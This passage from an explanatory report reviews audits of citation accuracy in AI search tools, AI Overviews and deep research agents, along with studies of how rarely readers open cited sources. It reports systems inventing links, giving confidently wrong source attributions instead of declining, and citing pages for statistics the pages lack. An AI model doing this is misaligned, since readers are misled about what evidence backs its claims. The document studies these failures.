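The four products differed in their models, search results and style as well as in how much they copied. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) isolated the effect of rewording by keeping the evidence the same. For each of 480 questions, they had GPT-4 build an answer almost entirely from word-for-word quotes. GPT-4 then rewrote that answer in three ways: as a close paraphrase, as a shorter version that could draw conclusions from the quotes, and as a freer version that could add information. For comparison, they included a plain list of source excerpts, answers from Google's Gemini, and answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources, to which a Google tool later added citations. Raters again scored usefulness with the citation markers removed.

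Answers were generally more useful the further their text was from the sources. One question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four sentences about the films and their directors but never said yes or no. The shorter version answered no, because one director was Argentine and the other British, and cited the quotes that established this.

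But the extra usefulness did not require bad citations. Precision stayed between 95% and 100% for the quoted answers and all three rewrites, because GPT-4 had selected its evidence before it wrote them. Precision was much lower for Gemini and for the answers with citations added afterwards. Worledge and colleagues counted a citation as precise if it supported at least one claim in the sentence, which is more lenient than the Stanford audit's rule, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable. Still, the contrast within their experiment suggests that the 2023 trade-off came largely from how the four search engines were built.

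The share of fully supported sentences fell as the rewriting became freer, partly because the freest version was allowed to add claims that the quotes didn't contain. The shorter version avoided most of this loss. Raters found it about as useful as Gemini's answers, but Gemini's share of fully supported sentences was more than 80% lower.

Rewording also made answers slower to check. Raters took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and about three times as long as for a quoted one when the citations had been added afterwards. Readers can check a quote by finding the words on the page and making sure the context doesn't change their meaning, but for a paraphrase they also have to decide whether it means the same thing as the source. Some of the threefold difference probably came from the number of links, since cited sentences in the slowest group averaged 3.14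 citations and quoted ones averaged 1.19. But Gemini's sentences, which never had more than one citation each, still took longer to check than the quoted answers or any of the rewrites.

### Sentences, truth and products that no longer exist

The Stanford audit scored whole sentences, so systems that wrote longer ones had more chances to fail recall. A citation counted only for the sentence that contained it, so if a system put one link at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, the earlier sentences counted as unsupported. Both rules make recall look worse than it might to a lenient reader.

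Liu and colleagues also measured whether sources supported the answers, not whether the answers were true. YouChat's reply about cooperation and competition had zero recall but contained nothing obviously false, so YouChat may have deserved some of its high utility ratings. The audit can't separate raters who liked correct answers without sources from raters who liked wrong ones. The researchers called for work on accuracy too, because users might not bother to check sources. Liu told Stanford HAI that he trusts Wikipedia and almost never checks its sources. Wikipedia's editors do some of that checking for readers, but nobody had reviewed the answers that these systems wrote on the spot.

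All four products have changed or shut down since the raters used them. Neeva said on 20 May 2023 that it would shut down its search engine on 2 June, according to CRN's *Snowflake Acquires Neeva, Brings Generative AI Search Capabilities To Its Data Cloud*. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Microsoft Copilot that November, according to an update to Mehdi and Spataro's *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023). Perplexity and You.com, the company behind YouChat, are still in business but now use newer models. The audit's percentages describe the products as they were in early 2023, and current products need their own audits.

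## Audits of search summaries, news answers and research reports

In early 2023, the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences that the Stanford raters checked. Most audits of later products use a language model to check claims, because it can compare tens of thousands of them with their sources. One of the largest covers Google's AI Overviews.

### AI Overviews and the one claim in nine

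For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Roughly half the searches were about sports. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the searches (13.7%), and for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions.

Both stages of the check used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. The model first split each overview into single-fact claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone. It then labeled each claim using the text of the pages that the overview cited (usually about eight). A claim passed if a page stated it outright or supported it in looser terms. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% did not pass.

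Most of the failures were claims that no cited page mentioned, which made up 7.0% of all claims. One overview stated that AXS sold tickets for Coachella 2026, but its sources listed only other sellers. A cited page contradicted another 2.7% of the claims. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while its source stated that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, as when one dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another to 2024. These claims would arguably pass the "according to" test, because one of the pages supports them. Without them, the failure rate is 9.6%.

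The check was lenient because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The support could also be very loose. One overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, and the claim passed although the source that mentioned that time was describing the 2025 ceremony. A reader who opens only the nearest link would probably find no support more often than one time in nine.

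The check was too harsh in other respects. The researchers could not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the references. If those sites supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Only 48.2% of climate claims passed, largely because forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them. Google may have reported those forecasts correctly, though a reader who clicked through a few hours later would also have found the pages changed.

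Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too generous. The model marked 85% of all claims as clearly supported, but only 20 of those verdicts were rechecked. If one in 20 of the claims with that label had actually failed, the overall failure rate would rise by about four percentage points.

Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and only 41.9% of overviews had support for all of them. If failures were spread at random, that share would be about 0.89<sup>13</sup>, or 22%, so the failures must cluster in some overviews. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims. The failures therefore do not cluster much in overviews with weaker sources, and citing more reputable sites would probably not fix the problem.

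### A worse result for health questions

Health looked like the safest category in that audit, with 94.8% of its claims supported, but only 74 of the overviews covered it. Five months later, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result. On 16–18 September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Their checker was HallOumi, a small open model that classifies statements as supported or unsupported by a document.

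HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than the human coders, and after correcting for its errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

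The strict checker explains only part of the gap between the two audits. On a sample of 100 statements, human coders found support for only 67%, compared with 54% for HallOumi. The questions were also much harder, averaging 44 words and often describing a personal situation, whereas trending searches are usually a few words long. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on the shorter questions alone, their main conclusions held, but many of those questions were still long by the standards of ordinary searches. Whole sentences are also more likely to fail a support check than single-fact claims. Google may also have changed the system between April and September, and neither audit can isolate that effect.

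Overviews whose sources supported more of their statements were not noticeably better medical answers. The correlation between an overview's share of supported statements and its score on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with them. A reader who checked the links would learn whether the pages back the advice but would not catch omissions, which accounted for most of the points the overviews lost on those criteria.

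### Naming the article behind an excerpt

A widely cited error rate for AI search measures how often tools fail to identify a news article from an excerpt, which is a different skill from answering a reader's question. The rate comes from *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and gave every excerpt to eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3. Each tool had to name the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

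Finding the original articles should have been easy, because the researchers picked only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within its first three results. When the tools couldn't find an article, they rarely declined to answer and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools invented links. Licensing content to AI companies did not guarantee publishers correct citations.

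This test is the reverse of an audit of support, because the user supplied the text and the tool had to find its source. Several tools linked to syndicated or copied versions of an article, which is the wrong answer when the question asks for the original publisher. But a copy contains the same words, so it would support any claim drawn from them. The figure is therefore much better evidence about whether publishers get credit for their work than about whether citations in ordinary answers support the claims attached to them. It does show that the tools tend to name a wrong source rather than none, which is a problem for readers who take a named source as a sign of care.

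A more recent news test found much higher accuracy, again on a different task. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories between 9 and 22 February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Scores fell by 16–17% on average when the researchers removed the answer options. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong page or no relevant page, and models that found a correct source almost always took the right answer from it. Accuracy also dropped to between 19% and 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise. The scores don't measure whether the cited pages supported the answers.

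### Links and claims in research reports

Deep research agents cite many more pages than chatbots, which gives them more chances to fail. Rao and colleagues found that two such agents invented 10.7% of the links in their reports, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The combined figure for the agents mostly reflects Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than any of OpenAI's ordinary search models in the same test, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed.

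The same Gemini model invented only 4.8% of its links when it used ordinary search, so something about the longer process seems to have raised the rate. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent combining many pages may blend their addresses into plausible new ones. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per query, and 13.3% of them were invented, or about 15 per report.

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* scored reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. Software paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the pages, and a model judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The study calls the support score "Fact Check", but it measures whether the cited page supports the facts, not whether they are true. After rounding, 100% of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 93.7%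 led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% of its sentence–citation pairs passed the support check. The best model on this check, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8%, and the worst, an open model, scored 24.4%.

Two of the scoring rules probably lowered these figures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model had not based on the cited page. The judge also failed any pair it was uncertain about. The effect of these rules depends on where a model places its links, so small gaps between models mean little.

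The study then varied how many tool calls (searches and other actions) the agents could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the fall to overload, where a model that has read many pages confuses which fact came from which page. Longer reports may also contain more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, readers who see a long list of sources as a sign of thoroughness would trust the reports with the weakest support.

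### Tracing an error to one step

Most research agents consist of several models with separate jobs. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. A fact can lose its citation, or pick up the wrong one, each time it passes from one model to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where this happened in Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems that ranked among the best on a public leaderboard.

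They began with sentences in the final report that needed a citation and lacked adequate support. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each failed sentence, a model judge looked at what the orchestrator had received and asked, in order:

1. Does the input support the sentence? If not, the orchestrator made something up.
2. Does the cited part of the input support it? If not, the orchestrator relied on material that had no source.
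3. Does the sentence carry a citation? If not, the orchestrator dropped it.
4. Do the sentence's citations cover everything it says? If not, some are missing.

If the sentence passed all four checks, the judge repeated them on the model that had written the input, and so on back to the original web page. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

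In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved lost or incomplete citations, and the rest involved invented content. MS-Agent's orchestrator sometimes cited the system's own internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, mostly invented content. It repeatedly cited sources for precise statistics they didn't contain, which is the kind of error readers are least likely to suspect.

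The 84.7% figure overstates the share of errors that began at the final step. The tracing started with the orchestrator and stopped at the first error, so when both the orchestrator and the researcher had mishandled a sentence, it attributed the error to the orchestrator. Judged separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. Copying excerpts from single web pages was the most reliable step, with errors only 3.8% of the time.

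Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator those excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. Across 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while a separate score for report quality hardly changed. The standard errors on the recall scores were about four points, so the gain in recall is uncertain. This fits the earlier finding that answers built from quotations have more reliable citations.

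### What the newest models show

These audits tested models that have since been replaced, so their rates of invented links may not hold for newer models. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) used the same categories as Rao and colleagues and found that only 1–2% of cited links were invented. The links came from conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and from 1,000 prompts replayed on models released between February and May 2026, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3.

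Even the references that models write from memory have become fairly reliable. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers without searching. They matched 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model reasoned briefly and 84.8% when it reasoned for longer. Some of the unmatched references may also exist.

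Support has not clearly improved in the same way. Amani and colleagues found that only 30–46% of claims, depending on the platform, were supported by the citation directly after them. The rest include claims with no citation beside them, so the figure doesn't mean that most citations were wrong. Other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims, and pages the system had retrieved but not cited supported others. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the system had retrieved, and these scored lowest for factual accuracy.

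Newer versions of a model do not always do better on the same test. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% for support, compared with 76.8% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5, from 51.8% to 58.7%.

The evidence on still newer systems is thinner. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from nine systems, including ChatGPT's deep research tool running on GPT-6. Its model judge checked only claims that could affect the verdict and included the findings in a broader score for evidence. That is a reasonable way to choose between reports, but it doesn't measure what share of GPT-6's citations would fail if someone checked them all.

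### Why the percentages do not form a trend line

| System | Date | Unit counted | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight AI search tools | Published March 2025 | Query asking for an excerpt's source | Researchers, against the known article | Over 60% wrong |
| Ten models and research agents | Mostly 2025 models | Link | Software and a web archive | 3–13% invented |
| AI Overviews, factual questions | February 2026 | Whole overview | HallOumi | 39% correct and fully supported |
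| AI Overviews, trending searches | March–April 2026 | Single-fact claim, against all cited pages | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11.0% unsupported |
| 14 models writing research reports | Published May 2026 | Sentence paired with a citation | Model judge | 24–77% supported |
| Three open-source research agents | 2026 | Sentence that needs a citation | GPT-5 mini | 7.1%, 28.5% and 58.7% supported |
| Four chatbots | Published September 2026 | Single-fact claim, against the adjacent citation | A small model from each company | 30–46% supported |
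| AI Overviews, health questions | September 2026 | Cited statement | HallOumi, corrected for its errors | 56.7% supported |

Read from top to bottom, the table seems to show citations improving until spring 2026 and then collapsing. But almost every row changes the questions, the unit and the checker along with the system. The checker alone can move the result a long way. Suppose that a share $u$ of citations is truly unsupported, and that a checker catches a share $S$ of those and accepts a share $R$ of the good ones. It will then report the following share as unsupported:

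$$uS + (1-u)(1-R)$$

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* measured $S$ and $R$ on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages. AttrScore, a small model trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim, accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but caught 92% of the unsupported ones. If 10% of a system's citations were unsupported, AttrScore would flag 14% of all the citations as unsupported, and GPT-4o would flag 58%.

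Estimates varied less on the output of real research agents, presumably because most of those citations were easier to judge. Five checkers reviewing the same citations still gave estimates of the unsupported share ranging from about 3% to about 18%. They mostly agreed on which citations were good but often disagreed on which to flag.

Measuring a trend requires asking the same questions and using the same method at two dates. The closest case is an audit by Oumi, which tested AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, before and after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to Search Engine Land, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91% between October and February. Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, though the later figure comes from TechRepublic's *Google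 AI Overviews*. The audit also counted unsupported side remarks, so longer overviews could account for some of the increase. Even so, the upgrade made the answers more often correct but harder to confirm from their own sources.

### How often human authors get citations wrong

A failure rate for AI citations means little unless we know how often people make the same mistake. Medical researchers have for decades studied quotation errors, in which a reference does not support the author's claim. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found 46 studies of these errors, covering 32,000 quotations and references. Their earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). It put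 major errors at 11.9% and minor ones at 11.5%.

Some of these errors arise because authors don't read what they cite. *GhostCite* (2026) cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of citations from other papers without consulting the original. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning to readers from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". According to the review, quotation errors are a particular problem for physicians and the public, who don't specialize in the topic and are less likely to notice them.

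The citations that the better AI systems provide are about as reliable as those in medical journals. In Jeong's biomedical audit, 15.9% of citations failed, which is within the 95% confidence interval for major errors in medical journals (8.4% to 16.6%). However, one model supplied most of the citations, so this figure understates the failure rate of the weaker agents. The average across models was about 30%. AI-Q's citation precision was 87.6%, so 12.4% of its citations were unsupported, which is also close to the human rate for major errors.

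The human studies count errors among the references that authors chose to give, so they resemble measures of citation precision. They don't count claims that needed a reference and had none, so they offer no baseline for citation recall, where AI systems tend to do worse. Journal articles also make technical claims that are easy to misstate, while many AI Overviews answer simple questions about sports or films, which a person copying from the page would rarely get wrong. The older estimates describe authors working without AI. Current papers would be a less reliable baseline for human error, since *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that preprint moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of invented references.

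In a fairer comparison, people and systems would answer the same questions, and the same raters would check both sets of answers. DeepMind did this for GopherCite in 2022, and on short factual questions the raters accepted the system's answers almost as often as the human-written ones.

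## How often people open the sources

The raters in the Stanford audit opened cited pages because their task required it. Ordinary readers can choose whether to open them, and their browsing records show that they rarely do. The published rates are hard to compare because some researchers divide clicks by page visits, others by searches, and others by all the clicks people made.

### One page visit in a hundred

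The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that these adults made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had a summary.

The 1% is a share of page visits, including visits by people who never read the summary or who only wanted to reach a particular website. The share of people who ever open a source must be higher. The 1% doesn't show how often people checked an answer they doubted.

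Pew's software recorded the addresses people visited but not what was on their screens. The researchers therefore repeated the searches in April, collected up to three links from each summary, and counted a click if the next address a person visited matched one of them. This method missed clicks on further links and on links that had changed since March. It could also overcount, because when a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that on phones, a summary may show no sources until the user expands it. The true rate could be somewhat above or below 1%, but it is very unlikely to be high. By a rough estimate, the 1% figure comes from fewer than 250 clicks, too few to show which kinds of question prompt people to check.

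Some studies report much higher rates. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a usability study that found click rates of 7.4% on desktop computers and 19% on phones for links inside AI Overviews. If those figures count people rather than page visits, they could be consistent with Pew's, because someone with a 1% chance of clicking on each visit has about an 8% chance of clicking at least once in eight visits.

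### Wikipedia readers rarely click either

People seldom opened references before AI summaries existed. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi and colleagues (2020) logged clicks on references in the English Wikipedia for a month. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile.

By this measure, people open the sources of AI summaries about three times as often as they open Wikipedia's. The comparison is loose, because Wikipedia lists its references at the bottom of what may be a long article, while Google's desktop page puts links next to a summary that is typically 67 words long. Still, a low click rate alone doesn't show that AI has made readers less careful.

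Many readers who clicked on Wikipedia's references were probably not checking a claim. They clicked references more often in short and low-quality articles, and Piccardi and colleagues think they were probably looking for information the article lacked. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports that words such as "obituary", "married" and "sex" in the text around a reference strongly predict a click. Readers of AI summaries presumably also click out of curiosity, so the share of visits in which someone checks a claim is probably below Pew's 1%.

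Even at 0.29%, a Wikipedia article with 100,000 views a month gets about 290 views in which someone opens a reference. Any of those readers can correct a mistake for later readers, while someone who finds an error in a chatbot's answer usually helps nobody else.

### What happens when Google hides the summary

A reader who doubts a summary can also check it against the ordinary search results. Pew's participants clicked one of these results in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one. These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But Google tends to show summaries for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway, so we can't conclude from these data that the summaries caused the differences.

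*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,065 people in the United States. A desktop Chrome extension removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. The other group saw Google unchanged. In each group, over 95% either noticed no change or weren't sure. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden. On other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

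Nearly all of the effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page. The effect was also larger among participants who had said they were comfortable with AI tools. When overviews were visible, they made 0.14 fewer outside clicks per search than the others, but when overviews were hidden, the gap was only 0.01. Some people apparently stop looking when they see an overview. The pattern for trust in AI information was similar but weaker, and could be due to chance.

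These figures count clicks on any outside link. In a later essay for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. That comes to about three source clicks per hundred searches that showed an overview if "all clicks" means outside clicks on those searches, or about ten if it means outside clicks on all searches. Both estimates exceed Pew's 1%, perhaps because all the participants used desktop computers, where Wikipedia's readers also click more.

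Reid (2025), who heads Google Search, argued in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that AI was improving the traffic Google sends to websites. Reid has also said that AI Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", visits that people quickly abandon. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, Agarwal and Sen tested that idea in a revised version of their paper and found no measurable difference in quality. With or without overviews, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Ten seconds may be enough to find a date on a page but not to check most claims, so even the small number of recorded clicks overstates how much people check.

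### Fewer clicks in AI Mode, and less trust

Google's AI Mode replaces the page of results with a conversation. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of participants to it whenever they searched. This group averaged 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google. They clicked no outside links in 70% of their searches, compared with 60% for ordinary Google users. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which if anything overstates AI Mode's click rate.

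Many people dropped out of this group, and some installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode. Those who stayed were presumably happier with AI answers than those who left, so the comparison is no longer a clean experiment. Even so, they rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 among people using ordinary Google.

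Wang, Gleason and colleagues found a larger drop in a separate experiment with 1,100 people. AI Mode reduced the share of searches that led to an outside website by 18.8 percentage points, while removing Google's AI features raised it by 8.8 points, according to Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Participants in AI Mode also trusted the information on Google less and complained that it was hard to reach specific websites.

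People in that experiment opened fewer pages and trusted the information less, so a low click rate alone doesn't show trust. Some may have doubted an answer but not looked into it further. Others may have checked elsewhere, since AI Mode also increased the use of rival search engines by 11.2 points.

Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported on 1 December that across ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search. These early figures come from a small sample, but they are among the most recent available.

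### Students who were asked to judge accuracy

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and to evaluate the answers' accuracy. One question was why leaves change color in the fall across different species and regions. The task gave the students a reason to care whether every detail was right, which people using a search engine may not have. The instructions didn't mention the references, so the students decided for themselves whether to use them.

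Hover rates and click rates were below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. It was high even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated the least accurate of the nine assistants, at 2.27 out of 4. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at any of its references.

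Ouyang and Narechania don't specify whether the rates are shares of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students clicked each one independently with a probability of 12%, they would have opened at least one source for about 70% of its answers. If the 12% is a share of answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%. The share of answers is the more likely reading, because the researchers say students often looked at no references. The study had only 12 students and used assistants from July 2025, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that students didn't routinely open sources even when asked about accuracy.

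The students' task was close to a paid rater's, but their behavior is only indirect evidence about paid raters. A developer can require raters to open each source, or show them quotes as OpenAI and DeepMind did. It can also pay a fixed amount per comparison, which rewards raters for finishing quickly. Raters could therefore check far more than these students or even less, and readers' click records can't show which.

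### The odds of finding a bad citation

Small differences in how often people check have large effects on what they find. Suppose an answer has eight citations, the median that Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews, and each has a one-in-four chance of being unsupported. A reader examines each citation with probability $q$, where examining means opening the page and reading enough to notice any problem. If the reader's choices are independent of each other and of which citations are bad, and the faults are also independent, the chance of finding at least one unsupported citation is:

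$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q}{4}\right)^8$$

This gives about 18% when $q$ is 0.1 and 2% when $q$ is 0.01. If exactly two of the eight citations are bad, rather than two on average, the results are 19% and 2%.

The assumption that readers decide independently whether to check each citation is doubtful, because some people check everything and others check nothing. If one reader in ten checks all eight citations and the rest check none, readers still check 10% of citations overall, but only 9% of readers find a bad one, because the same few readers find several in one answer.

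| How readers examine the eight citations | Chance that a reader finds a bad one |
|---|---|
| Each citation with probability 0.1 | 18% |
| One reader in ten examines all eight, the others none | 9% |
| Each citation with probability 0.01 | 2% |
| One reader in a hundred examines a single citation | 0.25% |

The last row is closest to Pew's record, which counted clicks per page visit rather than per citation. At that rate, a reader would go through about 400 such answers before finding a bad citation. Readers who check suspicious-looking claims would do better than the figures in the table, if bad citations do look suspicious. The chances of finding a bad citation are lower if readers sometimes open the right page but miss the problem.

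Raters need to catch enough faults to change the vote. Suppose an answer with bad citations wins 60% of comparisons when the rater misses the fault, because it looks fuller, and 20% when the rater catches it. If raters catch the fault in a share $d$ of comparisons, the flawed answer wins a share $0.6 - 0.4d$, which stays above half until $d$ reaches a quarter. With eight citations and the same independence assumptions, raters would have to examine each citation with a probability of about 0.14 to reach that point. At 0.1 the flawed answer still wins 53% of the votes, and at 0.01 it wins 59%. A reward model trained on those votes would score it higher in both cases.

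### When not checking is reasonable

Someone who wants to know which actor had a minor part in a film loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer contains an error that matters, $s$ the chance that checking reveals it, $L$ the cost of acting on it, and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when:

$$p \cdot s \cdot L > c$$

The raters in the Stanford audit took about four minutes per cited answer, which costs $1 at $15 an hour. If $p$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.8, a full check is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $12.50. For most questions about films and sports, an error would cost much less. Search researchers call it "good abandonment" when people leave a results page without clicking because they already have what they need.

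Some experiments support this defense. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google and performed no worse. Checking can also fail if it leads to another bad source. The paper cites Aslett and colleagues, who found that searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

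Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question appeared beside a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Different people could see different answers to the same question, such as "Colombia" or "Venezuela". Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Since participants chose when to search, they may have searched mostly on questions they found hard, which would hide some of the benefit.

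The argument for not checking depends on people checking more when an answer is riskier. Yazan and colleagues found that whether participants checked depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer. Some participants always checked, even when the chatbot was right, and others never did. The questions paid only £0.10 each, so those who never checked may have been sensibly saving time, and might have checked if more had been at stake. But Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues, in which people with access to AI checked facts less often and gave less accurate answers than people without it.

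Readers also have to guess how likely an error is before they check, and they may guess badly. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style, although warmth is unrelated to accuracy. The stakes can also be hard to judge. The parent who asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head may have thought the question was routine.

A narrower defense is more convincing, in which a reader ignores most of an answer's citations and opens only the one behind the claim that a decision depends on. If that takes 30 seconds and $p$ and $s$ stay the same, checking is worthwhile once an error would cost more than about $1.60. The reader still has to notice which claim matters, and that claim must have a citation.

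Readers have less reason to check sources as systems improve. If the chance of an important error fell from 10% to 2%, a four-minute check would be worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $62.50. Each reader could be right to check less, but readers would then be less likely to catch the errors that remained.

This reasoning doesn't excuse raters, who bear almost none of the risk when they skip a check. A reader who skips one bears most of the risk, but a false claim that a rater misses harms the people who later use a model trained on the rater's vote.

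## Experiments with random and broken citations

To measure whether an unopened citation makes readers trust an answer more, researchers have to change the citations while keeping the answer's wording the same. Click records only show how seldom readers open sources. Two teams ran such experiments within three weeks of each other, in March and early April 2024. One attached links from other people's questions, and the other replaced a good link with a broken or irrelevant one.

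### Citations from someone else's question

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each participant asked ten questions of their own in a search box with the instruction "Ask any question." GPT-4 answered, software cut long answers to three sentences, and the participant rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. People who choose their own questions probably care about the answers, though they may already know some of them.

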